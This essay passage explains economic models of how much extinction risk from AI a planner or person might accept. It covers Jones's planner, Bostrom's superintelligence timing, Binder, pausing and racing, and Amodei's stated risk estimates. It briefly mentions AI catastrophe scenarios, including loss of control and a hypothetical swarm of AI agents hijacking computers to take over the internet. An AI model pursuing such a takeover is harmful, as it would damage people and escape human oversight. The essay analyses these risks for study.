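In the decision rule from the first section, G stood for how good life would be if AI went well. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, worked out how large G might be if AI brought great wealth or cures for diseases. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final version published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma*, 2024), he asked when society should continue the rapid progress of AI and when it should stop. His models use a social planner, an imaginary figure who chooses for everyone and wants the best average result.

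### How the planner compares wealth with life

The planner has to weigh being richer against being alive. For this Jones needed a utility function, a formula that scores how good a year of life is for someone who consumes a given amount. He used a standard one:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

In the model, c is a person's yearly consumption, with today's US average set to 1. The parameter γ (gamma) measures risk aversion in the economists' sense. When a person becomes twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. Death has a value of 0, and the constant ū sets how much better than death an ordinary life is.

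To choose ū, Jones started from US estimates that value the life of a 40-year-old, with perhaps 40 years left, at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. A year at today's living standard therefore has a utility of 6 in the model, which makes ū equal to 6, 7 or 6.5 when γ is 1, 2 or 3, respectively.

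| Consumption compared with today | Score if γ = 1 | Score if γ = 2 | Score if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.38 |
| 55 times | 10.01 | 6.98 | just under 6.5 |
| without limit | no limit | 7 | 6.5 |

When γ exceeds 1, the term after ū is negative and shrinks toward zero as people get richer, so the score rises toward ū but never passes it. With γ = 2, the average American already scores 6 out of a possible 7, so infinite wealth would add only one point.

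When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and has no ceiling. In Alexander's argument from Kelly's rule, a logarithm ruled out accepting any chance of losing everything. In Jones's model, it makes the planner accept more risk, because Jones assigns death a utility of 0, which makes it a finite loss that a large enough gain can outweigh.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the simpler of Jones's two models, the planner chooses only how many years, T, to run an AI. While it runs, consumption grows by 10% a year and there is a 1% chance each year that everyone dies. Jones wrote that his risk figures were "completely made up". He chose 10% growth, five times the usual US rate, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. To keep the mathematics short, the model treats all the growth and danger as arriving at once. With growth rate g and yearly risk δ, humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and if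 it does, people consume e^(gT) forever after.

Running the AI slightly longer brings an extra chance δ of losing a life worth u(c). It also adds growth worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. The planner should stop when the loss equals the gain, which is when

u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, which is 6 today. It rises as people get richer because each dollar matters less to them while their lives matter at least as much. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. So the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

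With γ = 1, the left side is 6 + log c. It reaches 10 when log c is 4, so people are about 55 times as rich as today. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. With γ = 2, the left side is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer than today. That takes 4.5 years, at a total risk of about 4%. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a total risk of about 2%.

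If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side falls to 5. A year of life is already worth six years of consumption, which exceeds 5, so none of these planners starts using AI. That includes the planner with log utility, whose best choice at a 1% risk is 40 years of AI.

These planners agree about the danger and behave very differently, but planners can also behave the same way while disagreeing about the danger. A planner with γ = 2 would run the AI for the full 40 years if the yearly risk were about 0.026%, because g/δ would then be about 381, which is the value of a year of life to people 55 times as rich as today. Two planners could therefore run the same AI for the same 40 years even if one put the total risk at 33% and the other at 1%.

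Jones concluded that the poor should be more willing than the rich to gamble on AI. In his model, a planner starts using AI only if the yearly risk is below the growth rate g divided by the current value of a year of life. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, that limit is 4% for people who consume half the US average, 1.7% for average Americans and 0.8% for people who consume twice the average.

AI executives are very rich, so on this reasoning they should be cautious unless their γ is unusually low. In an interview for *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones suggested that it might be. He said that if the entrepreneurs designing AI are very tolerant of risk, they may be more willing than the average person to take these gambles, but he had no measurements of their γ.

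### A single decision about whether to adopt AI

In Jones's second model, the planner decides once and for all. Adopting AI brings an immediate chance δ that every human dies. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10% a year, compared with 2% without AI, and people may also live longer. Jones added up the utility of everyone alive in every future year, counting later years for less, and called the total U. The planner adopts AI if

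(1 − δ) × U(with AI) > U(without AI).

The highest acceptable risk is therefore

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

This is the same rule as p* = 1 − 1/G, where G is now the ratio of the two totals.

For γ = 2, the total for each person alive today is

U = 7/r − 1/(r + g).

Here r is the yearly death rate plus the rate at which the planner discounts the future, after an allowance for births. Jones set each at 1%, so r is 2%. The first term, 350, is what the future would be worth if everyone lived at the ceiling from the start. The second term is how far the actual future falls short of that. Without AI, the shortfall is 25, so U is 325. With 10% growth, the shortfall is 8.3, so U is 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. G is 1.05, the same value that the invented people A and C put on success in the first section.

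Jones repeated the calculation for other values of γ and for an AI that also halves the death rate. He used γ = 1.01 to stand for log utility, because the model's formula requires γ above 1.

| Risk aversion γ | Cutoff if AI brings 10% growth | Cutoff if AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The first column of cutoffs falls steeply because of the ceiling. When γ is 2, wealth can at best remove the shortfall of 25. Jones checked this by imagining a singularity in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once. U rises to 350, but the cutoff is still only 7.1%, partly because ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half of the possible gain anyway.

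When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and a planner offered a singularity should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones called this result "unappealing" and noted that most economists work with higher values of γ.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached a similar conclusion about wealth by comparing scenarios in which AI takes over the world's main decisions. At what they consider a realistic level of risk aversion, their planner would pay a lot to prevent extinction, and may prefer to do without the technology if the risk can't be eliminated. They could overturn that result only by removing the ceiling on utility, and even then the planner would pay heavily to reduce the risk.

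### Why longer life raises the cutoff so much

Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy in the model, from 100 years to 200. For γ = 2, r falls from 2% to 1.5%, and the value of living at the ceiling rises from 350 to 466.7. U with AI becomes 458, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29%. Extra wealth only moves people closer to the ceiling on how good a year can be. Longer life gives them more good years, and the hundredth extra year counts as much as the first, apart from the discount for being further in the future.

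Jones described longer life and extinction risk as being "in the same units". Someone who dies of cancer and someone who dies in an AI catastrophe both lose the rest of their lives, so the planner adds the two dangers together and cares only about the total. An AI that halves ordinary deaths can therefore offset a large extinction risk directly, whereas wealth can compensate for that risk only through extra dollars, each worth less to people than the one before.

 

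Caring more about future generations makes this effect much stronger. Jones considered a planner who barely discounts the future and expects a singularity. If AI does nothing for life expectancy, the cutoff for γ = 2 drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what the planner values. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. Part of that rise occurs because the population grows faster when deaths fall and the birth rate stays the same. Jones therefore tried a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, in which a planner would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan. The planner in all these calculations counts people not yet born, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom has modeled how much people now alive would gain from much longer lives.

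### What an observer can learn from the decision to adopt

Suppose an observer knows that a planner expects 10% growth and sees the planner adopt AI. The planner's cutoff could be anywhere in Jones's table, from about 2% to 57%, so the observer can rule out only a risk estimate above 57%. If the planner refuses, the observer can rule out only estimates below about 2%.

The observer would gain most from knowing whether the planner expects AI to lengthen lives. If γ is 2 or 3, the cutoff is between 1.9% and 4.9% for a planner who expects AI only to increase wealth, and between 26.5% and 29% for one who also expects it to double lifespans. Two planners with γ = 3 who both put the risk of extinction at 10% would therefore choose differently if only one of them expected lifespans to double.

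Skeptical outsiders can underestimate how risky AI builders think AI is. Someone who regards talk of curing cancer as hype will judge the builders by the lower cutoffs and conclude that people who keep building must think the danger is tiny. If the builders believe in the cures, their risk estimates could be several times higher than the outsider supposes, even if the cures never arrive.

### How a company differs from the planner

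The planner counts everyone's losses, but a company may not. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies Jones's question to a market with two competing companies. Each company's AI becomes better and safer the longer the company works on it, but whichever company releases first wins the larger share of customers. Each company maximizes its own profit, so both release earlier than a planner would.

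In Qi's formulas, harm to the public affects the planner's total but not the companies' profits. A company would therefore choose the same release date even if it believed the harm was ten times as large, so we couldn't infer from the date how large it believes the harm to be. The assumption that public harm doesn't affect companies is better suited to harms such as misuse and misinformation. It is too strong for extinction, which would also kill the companies' executives. But executives who count their own deaths and not everyone else's would still accept more risk to the public than the planner would.

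Jones also sees the companies as caught in a race. He compared it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off (reported in Gilson, 2026).

Many people would also reject the planner's way of counting deaths. Jones pointed out that his planner treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. People who think human extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths would have lower cutoffs. This matters most for the high cutoffs in the table, because there the planner accepts a risk of extinction to prevent separate deaths.

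Other objections would raise the cutoffs. The economist Philip Trammell has questioned whether the ceiling on utility is fixed, because new products change what money can buy. An infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine. If AI raises the ceiling by inventing things nobody can buy today, abundance is worth more than Jones's planner assumes.

### Growth without AI, and the option to pause

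The simpler model also leaves out growth from other sources, so the planner has to choose between dangerous growth and no growth. In a 2024 forum post, Tom Houlden extended *The AI Dilemma* to let the economy grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off. For a planner close to log utility, with 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk while the AI runs, the optimal length of time to run it fell from 37 years to 15, and the total risk the planner accepts fell from about 31% to 14%. The change was modest in most of the other cases.

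Houlden then let the planner pause before switching the AI on. In one test, a six-month pause lowered the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, and the AI brought 30% growth once it was running. The pause was worthwhile only for planners who had a low γ and either discounted the future very little or got the larger reduction in risk. The others lost more by delaying the growth than they gained from the added safety.

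In another test, the planner could choose the length of the pause, and each year of waiting cut the yearly risk by about 10% or 20%. Houlden originally found that few planners should pause. In August 2025 he posted a correction because his code had found choices that were better than similar ones but not the best available. The corrected results favor pausing in cases the original results missed, so the original finding is unreliable.

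All of Houlden's planners start from the same yearly risk of 1%, yet some should pause and others should not. Refusing to pause is therefore poor evidence that a builder thinks AI is safe. The builder may doubt that waiting would reduce the danger, and Houlden warned that a pause is unlikely to help unless people use the time to make AI safer.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that AI will be developed and asked how much society should pay to make it safer. He began with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which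 is more than a year's GDP per person.

How much of that to spend depends on what the money can achieve. In his main example, Jones set the risk of extinction at 1% over ten years. He assumed that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy was to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowered the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only people now alive. If the planner also cares about one future generation of the same size, the best spending level rises to 29.5% of GDP.

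Because these inputs were guesses, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1% of GDP a year. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, either because the risk was very small or because spending did little to reduce it. By January 2026, according to Gilson, he was recommending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and said the right amount was far above current spending.

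Jones's two models undercut Baker's claim that executives who were really worried would shut their companies down, because they imply that a planner can build AI while taking the risk very seriously. In the earlier model, a planner with γ = 2 who puts the risk at 1% should adopt AI, since the cutoff is 4.9%. In the later model, a planner with the same γ and risk estimate should give up almost a sixth of national income to reduce the danger.

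Like the decision to build, a builder's safety budget does not reveal how risky they think AI is. The best amount to spend depends on the size of the risk multiplied by how well spending reduces it, so a small budget can mean either that a builder sees little danger or that they see little they can do about it. In his March 2025 paper, Jones assumed a 1% risk and roughly estimated the best amount to spend at 1.8% of GDP. In slides for a talk that July, he assumed a risk of only 0.1% but arrived at the same 1.8%, because he also assumed that spending would be ten times as effective.

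## Nick Bostrom's model: how age and hope of a longer life change the acceptable risk

Unlike Jones, Nick Bostrom considered only people who already exist when he asked how much risk would be worth taking. In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he calculated that launching superintelligence could lengthen their lives on average even if it were far more likely than not to kill them all.

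Few readers expected this from Bostrom, who since the early 2000s had argued for preventing extinction because of all the people who could live in the future. In 2003 he showed that, on this view, even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström noted that Bostrom still held his earlier view that building superintelligence too soon could well cause extinction. Bostrom's new sympathy for speed came from a change in whose lives he counted, so someone who inferred from it that his risk estimate had fallen would be wrong.

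### Surgery for a fatal illness

Bostrom thinks some writers are wrong to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe, while people who refuse superintelligence will still die of something else, as about 170,000 people do every day. When Yudkowsky and Soares warned that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, Bostrom replied that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

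Bostrom compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but if it works, it brings many more years in better health. Whether to operate depends on how dangerous the surgery is, how much life it could add, how long the patient would live without it, and whether a better surgeon might soon be available.

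The comparison fits humanity only if future generations don't count. A patient who dies on the operating table leaves other people behind, and when everyone now alive dies of old age, their descendants will carry on, but extinction would leave nobody. Bostrom explicitly took what philosophers call a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of existing people. He left for later work the impersonal perspective, which also considers people who might exist in the future.

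### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom began with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumed that the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's annual chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

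With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97.1%. This is the rule p* = 1 − 1/G again, with G equal to 35 because success makes the rest of a person's life 35 times as long.

The cutoff depends heavily on how many years success would add to people's lives. If it adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 years left instead of 40, the cutoff is 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. Bostrom also let success improve the quality of life. If each year after success is worth twice as much as a year today, the cutoff rises from 33.3% to 66.7%.

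In Bostrom's model, launching superintelligence at a 97% risk gives people an average of 42 more years instead of 40, but only because a 3% chance of 1,400 years makes up for a 97% chance of dying immediately. Very few people would want that gamble. Bostrom did not conclude that such a risk is acceptable, and he told a critic that calling it acceptable could be highly misleading, because the calculation shows only how average life expectancy changes under his assumptions. He also wrote that his analysis as a whole doesn't support any particular policy, since nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives and trying to change the date could itself do harm.

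### Age and health

Bostrom's average hides large differences between people. Someone who expects to die soon gives up less by gambling. He didn't calculate cutoffs for different ages, but his formula makes it easy to do so. Suppose success would give every person 20 more years:

| Years left without superintelligence | Years left after success | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 66.7% |
| 40 | 60 | 33.3% |
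| 60 | 80 | 25.0% |

Two hypothetical builders care only about how long they themselves will live, and both put the risk at 40%. The older builder has 10 years left and would have 18 on average after a launch, so she builds. The younger one has 60 years left and would have only 48 on average, so he refuses. They choose differently because of their ages, even though they agree about the danger and about what success would bring, and neither is more reckless than the other.

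A difference in age can also lead two builders to make the same choice even though they disagree about the danger. If the older builder put the risk at 60% and the younger one at 20%, both would build.

The difference between the builders nearly disappears if they expect much longer lives. With 1,400 years to gain, the cutoff is 99.3% for someone with 10 years left and 95.7% for someone with 60. So in this simple choice, a builder's age matters less than whether the builder believes that superintelligence will cure aging.

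Illness raises the cutoff because it shortens the life a person would lose if the launch failed and makes each remaining year worth less than a healthy year after a cure. Bostrom concluded that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Jones reached a similar conclusion about the poor. AI executives who are young, healthy and rich have more to lose than most people if a launch goes wrong.

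Longer life is only worth a risk to people who want it. Some people think a life is complete at around seventy, and that living much longer adds little. Bostrom called this the "full cup" view and accepted that it would justify a much later launch. He thought the view was mistaken, because people associate old age with pain, loneliness and decline, which superintelligence might remove. He cited a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left, but weaker evidence that people want to live for centuries.

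Knowing a builder's age tells an observer little about how much risk the builder would accept. In a footnote, Bostrom listed reasons why people's stated preferences about timing might not match what would be best for them. They may disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is or how good life would be afterwards. An old person may want to wait for a grandchild's sake, and others may care about generations not yet born. Some may want to hurry for glory, profit or influence. People can also misunderstand their own interests, or adjust what they say to make a good impression. A 70-year-old who wants to build quickly might therefore be hoping for a longer life, seeking fame or not very worried about the danger.

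### The option of waiting

The 97% cutoff comes from comparing a launch today with no launch ever. AI developers can also wait while researchers make AI safer, as a patient can postpone an operation until a better surgeon is available, but some people will die during the delay.

Bostrom assumed that people die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and at a much lower rate m₁ after a successful one, while safety research reduces the risk of launching at a rate r. To maximize average life expectancy, developers should launch once the risk has fallen to

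(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

For people with 40 years left, m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and m₁ is 1/1,400. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105, and the formula gives 18.6%, not 97.1%, as the highest risk at which people should launch today. If the risk is now 50%, they should wait 9.4 years for it to fall to 18.6%.

The option to wait also makes age matter again, even for people who expect to live 1,400 years after a successful launch. By the same formula, someone with 10 years left to live should launch at any risk below 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%. If both think the risk is 30% today, the older person should want to launch now and the younger one to wait about eight years. An observer could easily mistake the younger person's caution for a higher risk estimate.

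Bostrom then changed the model's assumptions about what people value. Each row of the table below keeps the changes from the rows above it. The waiting times are his and assume a risk that falls by 10% a year. The cutoffs for a choice between now and never follow from his formulas, but he printed only the first cutoff.

| Assumption | Cutoff if the choice is now or never | Wait if the risk is 20% today | Wait if the risk is 50% today |
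|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97.1% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for 3% less each year | 44.2% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | 72.1% | none | 6.7 years |
| People are averse to risk | 61.1% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting later years makes the largest difference to the first cutoff. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth only about 33 years today, because the distant centuries count for almost nothing. The 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. Success therefore makes the future less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable.

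Bostrom modeled risk aversion with the same kind of formula as Jones but applied it to years of life instead of consumption. He noted that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. But the level of risk aversion he took from health economics is mild enough that someone with it would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double the value of their remaining life. Anyone who finds this gamble appalling is more risk-averse than the people in the table's last row and should have lower cutoffs.

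The longest delays come when the risk starts very high and safety research lowers it slowly. If research is very fast, the risk soon becomes low and a short delay is enough. If research achieves nothing, waiting only lets more people die before the launch, so in Bostrom's simplest model people should launch immediately even at a risk of 95%.

### Racing to build, then pausing

Bostrom also considered when a pause would do the most good. He expected safety research to speed up once developers had a system capable enough to be dangerous, because researchers could then test that system and use it in their work. After a year or so they would have solved the easier problems, and progress would slow again.

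In one of Bostrom's scenarios, such a system is ten years away and the risk from an immediate launch would be 50%. Safety research reduces the risk by 5% a year at first, then by 70% a year for the first few months after the system exists and by 25% a year for the following year. If developers could build the system immediately, they should do so, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, a strategy Bostrom summed up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." They would launch 8.7 years sooner than if they had taken the full ten years and launched without a pause.

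So a builder could race ahead today while thinking that an immediate launch would have an even chance of killing everyone. An observer couldn't infer from the race how much risk the builder would accept at launch. But this strategy requires the builder to be able to pause before launching. Bostrom thought that a leading developer could use its lead over its rivals to take extra precautions, but noted that current leads are only a few months. A developer with a three-month lead can't pause for 1.3 years and stay ahead unless its rivals pause too.

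Bostrom thought a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might be unwilling to pause again later. It could also drive the work underground, shift it to the military or last forever. He therefore favored keeping any pause short and late, but he didn't estimate how likely these failures were.

### Objections and replies

Häggström accepted that superintelligence could greatly extend life, but he thought the model ignored most of what people care about. He suspected, without survey evidence, that the average person would dismiss as crazy the question of what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in order to live to 1,000, rather than answer 95% or even 1%. Häggström is 58, so he probably has less than the 40 years left that Bostrom assumed for the average person, and by the model's logic he should be in more of a hurry than most. He opposes rushing partly because he cares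 about future generations, whom the model leaves out.

Häggström also objected that Bostrom never mentioned consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence. Bostrom's surgery comparison makes the omission awkward, because surgeons normally need the patient's permission. When Jan Kulveit raised a related point in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that working out the tradeoffs can inform that decision whoever ought to make it. This is a reasonable defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle what should happen if most people refuse.

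Kulveit mainly objected that people have wishes that a count of healthy years doesn't capture, such as wanting their children to be happy or the world not to end. Bostrom agreed. He had argued in the paper that concern for relatives might roughly cancel out, since people who want a delay for their children's sake may also want to hurry for their parents' sake. Concern for descendants who don't exist yet can't cancel out this way, because no one in the model represents their interests. Bostrom said that the wish for humanity to continue belonged in the analysis he had put off.

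Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, was much harsher. He compared Bostrom's perspective to that of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing other people to avoid it. That description is unfair, because the model gives every living person's life equal weight. But Habryka also asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way, which is harder to answer. Under the simplest version of the model, a medieval king should have accepted a potion with a 4% chance of giving all his contemporaries 1,400 years of life and a 96% chance of killing them, in which case nobody alive today would have been born.

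Bostrom replied that he did not consider the person-affecting perspective correct or endorse its conclusions overall. He saw it as one part of a more complicated moral view and thought the parts were worth studying separately. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He expected almost any politician to call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Another commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, asked in the plainest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. People may well care about humanity's future, but not enough to give up a cure for their own diseases, and neither side had evidence of how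 they would choose.

Even a small concern for future generations can considerably delay the launch date people should choose. One critic of the model let people give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year. People who care only about their own lifespans should launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. If they are willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy, they can wait about 22 years, until the risk is 16%. Two builders who agree on the risk could therefore disagree for more than a decade about whether to launch, because one of them cares slightly more about people who don't exist yet.

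Other objections concern what the model leaves out for people alive now. One commenter feared a future in which the powerful used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's model assigns zero years of life to a failed launch, so it can't represent an outcome worse than death, and anyone who takes that possibility seriously should accept less risk. Others asked why he hadn't estimated the chance that medicine would extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify waiting longer. In one scenario with a 50% risk, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate before launch drops to the level he expected after a success. A builder's hurry may therefore reflect pessimism about ordinary medicine.

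Kulveit and Häggström were also worried because they expected people to repeat the paper's surgery comparison as an argument for speed and fall back on its narrow assumptions when challenged. Bostrom told Kulveit that this was plausible. The abstract begins with the surgery comparison and mentions the restriction to existing people only in the phrase "person-affecting stance". Marginal Revolution shared the abstract in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), and many of the blog's readers may not have understood that phrase.

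### A person's survival and humanity's survival

An earlier model, published by Binder in 2021 and cited by Bostrom, also shows the gap between what one person should risk and what humanity should risk. Binder assumed that humanity could go extinct in any year from a cause other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease, and that a safe superintelligence would end that danger. Waiting makes superintelligence safer but leaves humanity exposed for longer. If the background risk is m a year and the launch risk falls at a rate r, humanity is most likely to survive by launching when the launch risk has fallen to m/(m + r).

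If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the risk of launching falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 1%. A government that thinks it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, and cares only about surviving, should launch when the risk is about 9%. In Bostrom's model, a person with 40 years left has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If superintelligence would save that person from death, the same formula gives a cutoff launch risk of about 19%, almost exactly what Bostrom found. Binder concluded that actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity should.

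Safety research can therefore make superintelligence safer and still expose everyone to a danger that the government would otherwise have put off. Suppose the government in this example thinks the risk of launching is 15%, and so holds back. Researchers then publish a technique that lowers the risk to 5%. The government now launches, although humanity would have been better off if it had waited for 1%. An observer would be wrong to conclude from the launch that the government thought the danger negligible.

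AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) similarly argues that the personal downside of running a risk of extinction can be small compared with the benefits, even for someone who cares unusually much about humanity's future.

In Binder's example, self-preservation would keep a builder with 40 years left to live from launching only until the risk fell to 19%, but humanity would need the builder to wait until it fell to 1%.

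## Anthropic: a 25% risk estimate, the argument from rivals, and the delay of 2026

Bostrom and Binder each imagined a single actor who chooses when to launch superintelligence. Dario Amodei lacks that control because he runs only one of several companies that might build it, and he cites the others as a reason to continue. He has also stated a probability of disaster, described the benefits he hopes for and, in 2026, slowed part of Anthropic's work at some sacrifice.

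### What the 25% covers

In a 2023 interview on the podcast The Logan Bartlett Show, Amodei estimated a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. His estimate combined several dangers: an AI system going wrong by itself, people or nations misusing one, AI provoking conflicts, and society failing to cope with the change.

In September 2025 he gave the top of that range. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, an interviewer at a conference in Washington asked for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well."

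Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's quoted answer doesn't name a particular harm, and his other statements suggest that he had more than extinction in mind. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published a year later, lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among the risks of AI. The most specific danger it describes is a swarm of AI agents that might, within 6 to 12 months, take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Nearly everyone would survive that. So 25% is best read as a ceiling on his estimate of existential catastrophe, which could be much lower. Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, by contrast, was for AI killing all humans.

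The two percentages also add up to 100, which excludes a middling future in which AI cures some diseases and puts many people out of work. Amodei was probably giving a rough sense of the odds.

The mixture of harms matters because the decision rule gives catastrophe a value of 0. If the whole 25% were extinction, success would have to be worth more than 1.33 times life without AI for building to be worthwhile. If only 5% were extinction and the other 20% were a damaged world half as good as life without AI, success would have to be worth only more than 1.2 times life without AI. Someone who reads the 25% as extinction will therefore overestimate how good Amodei must expect success to be, or how much risk he must be willing to accept.

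It is also unclear whether the 25% applies to Anthropic's own AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and that the right choices could make it very small. He rejected the idea of "some fixed, random probability of disaster". If so, his 25% is a forecast of what the whole industry will do, including its mistakes, and his estimate for an AI that Anthropic builds could be quite different. For example, he would arrive at 25% if he gave Anthropic an even chance of building the decisive system first, with a 10% risk if it did and a 40% risk if someone else did. One commenter under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post by StanislavKrym, guessed that Amodei puts the risk below 1% if Anthropic gets there first. That guess is compatible with 25% overall if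 he thinks his rivals are dangerous enough.

### What he hopes to gain

Amodei's best-known account of AI's benefits is his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which argues that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and that human lifespans might double to about 150 years. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he summarized the earlier essay as a picture of what AI could do for biology, neuroscience, economic development, peace, and work and meaning.

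Amodei has personal reasons to care about medicine. He began his career as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up the search for treatments. His father died of a disease that, Amodei wrote, "was cured just a few years after his death." Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

In Jones's model, the hope of longer life could by itself explain Amodei's conduct. A planner with a γ of 2 who expects AI to double lifespans should accept a risk of up to 29%, so a person who believed what Amodei wrote about lifespans could build AI at a 25% risk even if nobody else were able to build it.

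Amodei's experience is a good reason to believe that he sincerely wants the cures, but it doesn't make them likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays with AI's great potential, and that he asserts more than he argues that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. Having watched a cure arrive too late, Amodei might also find it painful to conclude that the search for cures should slow down.

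### Adding rivals to the decision rule

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also argued that stopping AI development is untenable, because if one company stopped, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

The decision rule from the first section can include this argument. It assumed that if the builder refrains, nobody builds, an outcome worth 1. Now let q be the chance that someone else builds instead, and r the risk of catastrophe when they do. If the rival succeeds, the world still gets the benefits, worth G. So a person should build if

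(1 − p)G > q(1 − r)G + (1 − q).

The left side is the average result of building, and the right side is the average result of stopping, which now includes the chance that a rival goes ahead.

Suppose a builder puts the risk at 25% and has modest hopes, with G at 1.05. Building is worth 0.75 × 1.05, or 0.7875. With no rivals, stopping is worth 1, so this builder stops. Now suppose a rival would run a risk of 30%. The rival's attempt is worth 0.7 × 1.05, or 0.735, so stopping is worth 1 − 0.265q. Once q passes about 80%, stopping is worth less than building, so the builder switches to building even though p is still 25%.

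The point at which the choice flips depends on both risks:

| Builder's own risk p | Rival's risk r | Build if the chance that a rival builds exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26% | 95% |
| 25% | 30% | 80% |
| 25% | 40% | 57% |
| 20% | 40% | 43% |
| 50% | 60% | 82% |

*(G = 1.05 throughout.)*

The fourth row uses numbers from another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, who defended Anthropic's conduct by saying that things might have about an 80% chance of going right with Anthropic and 60% with anyone else. On those numbers, Anthropic should continue if it thinks a rival is even moderately likely to take its place.

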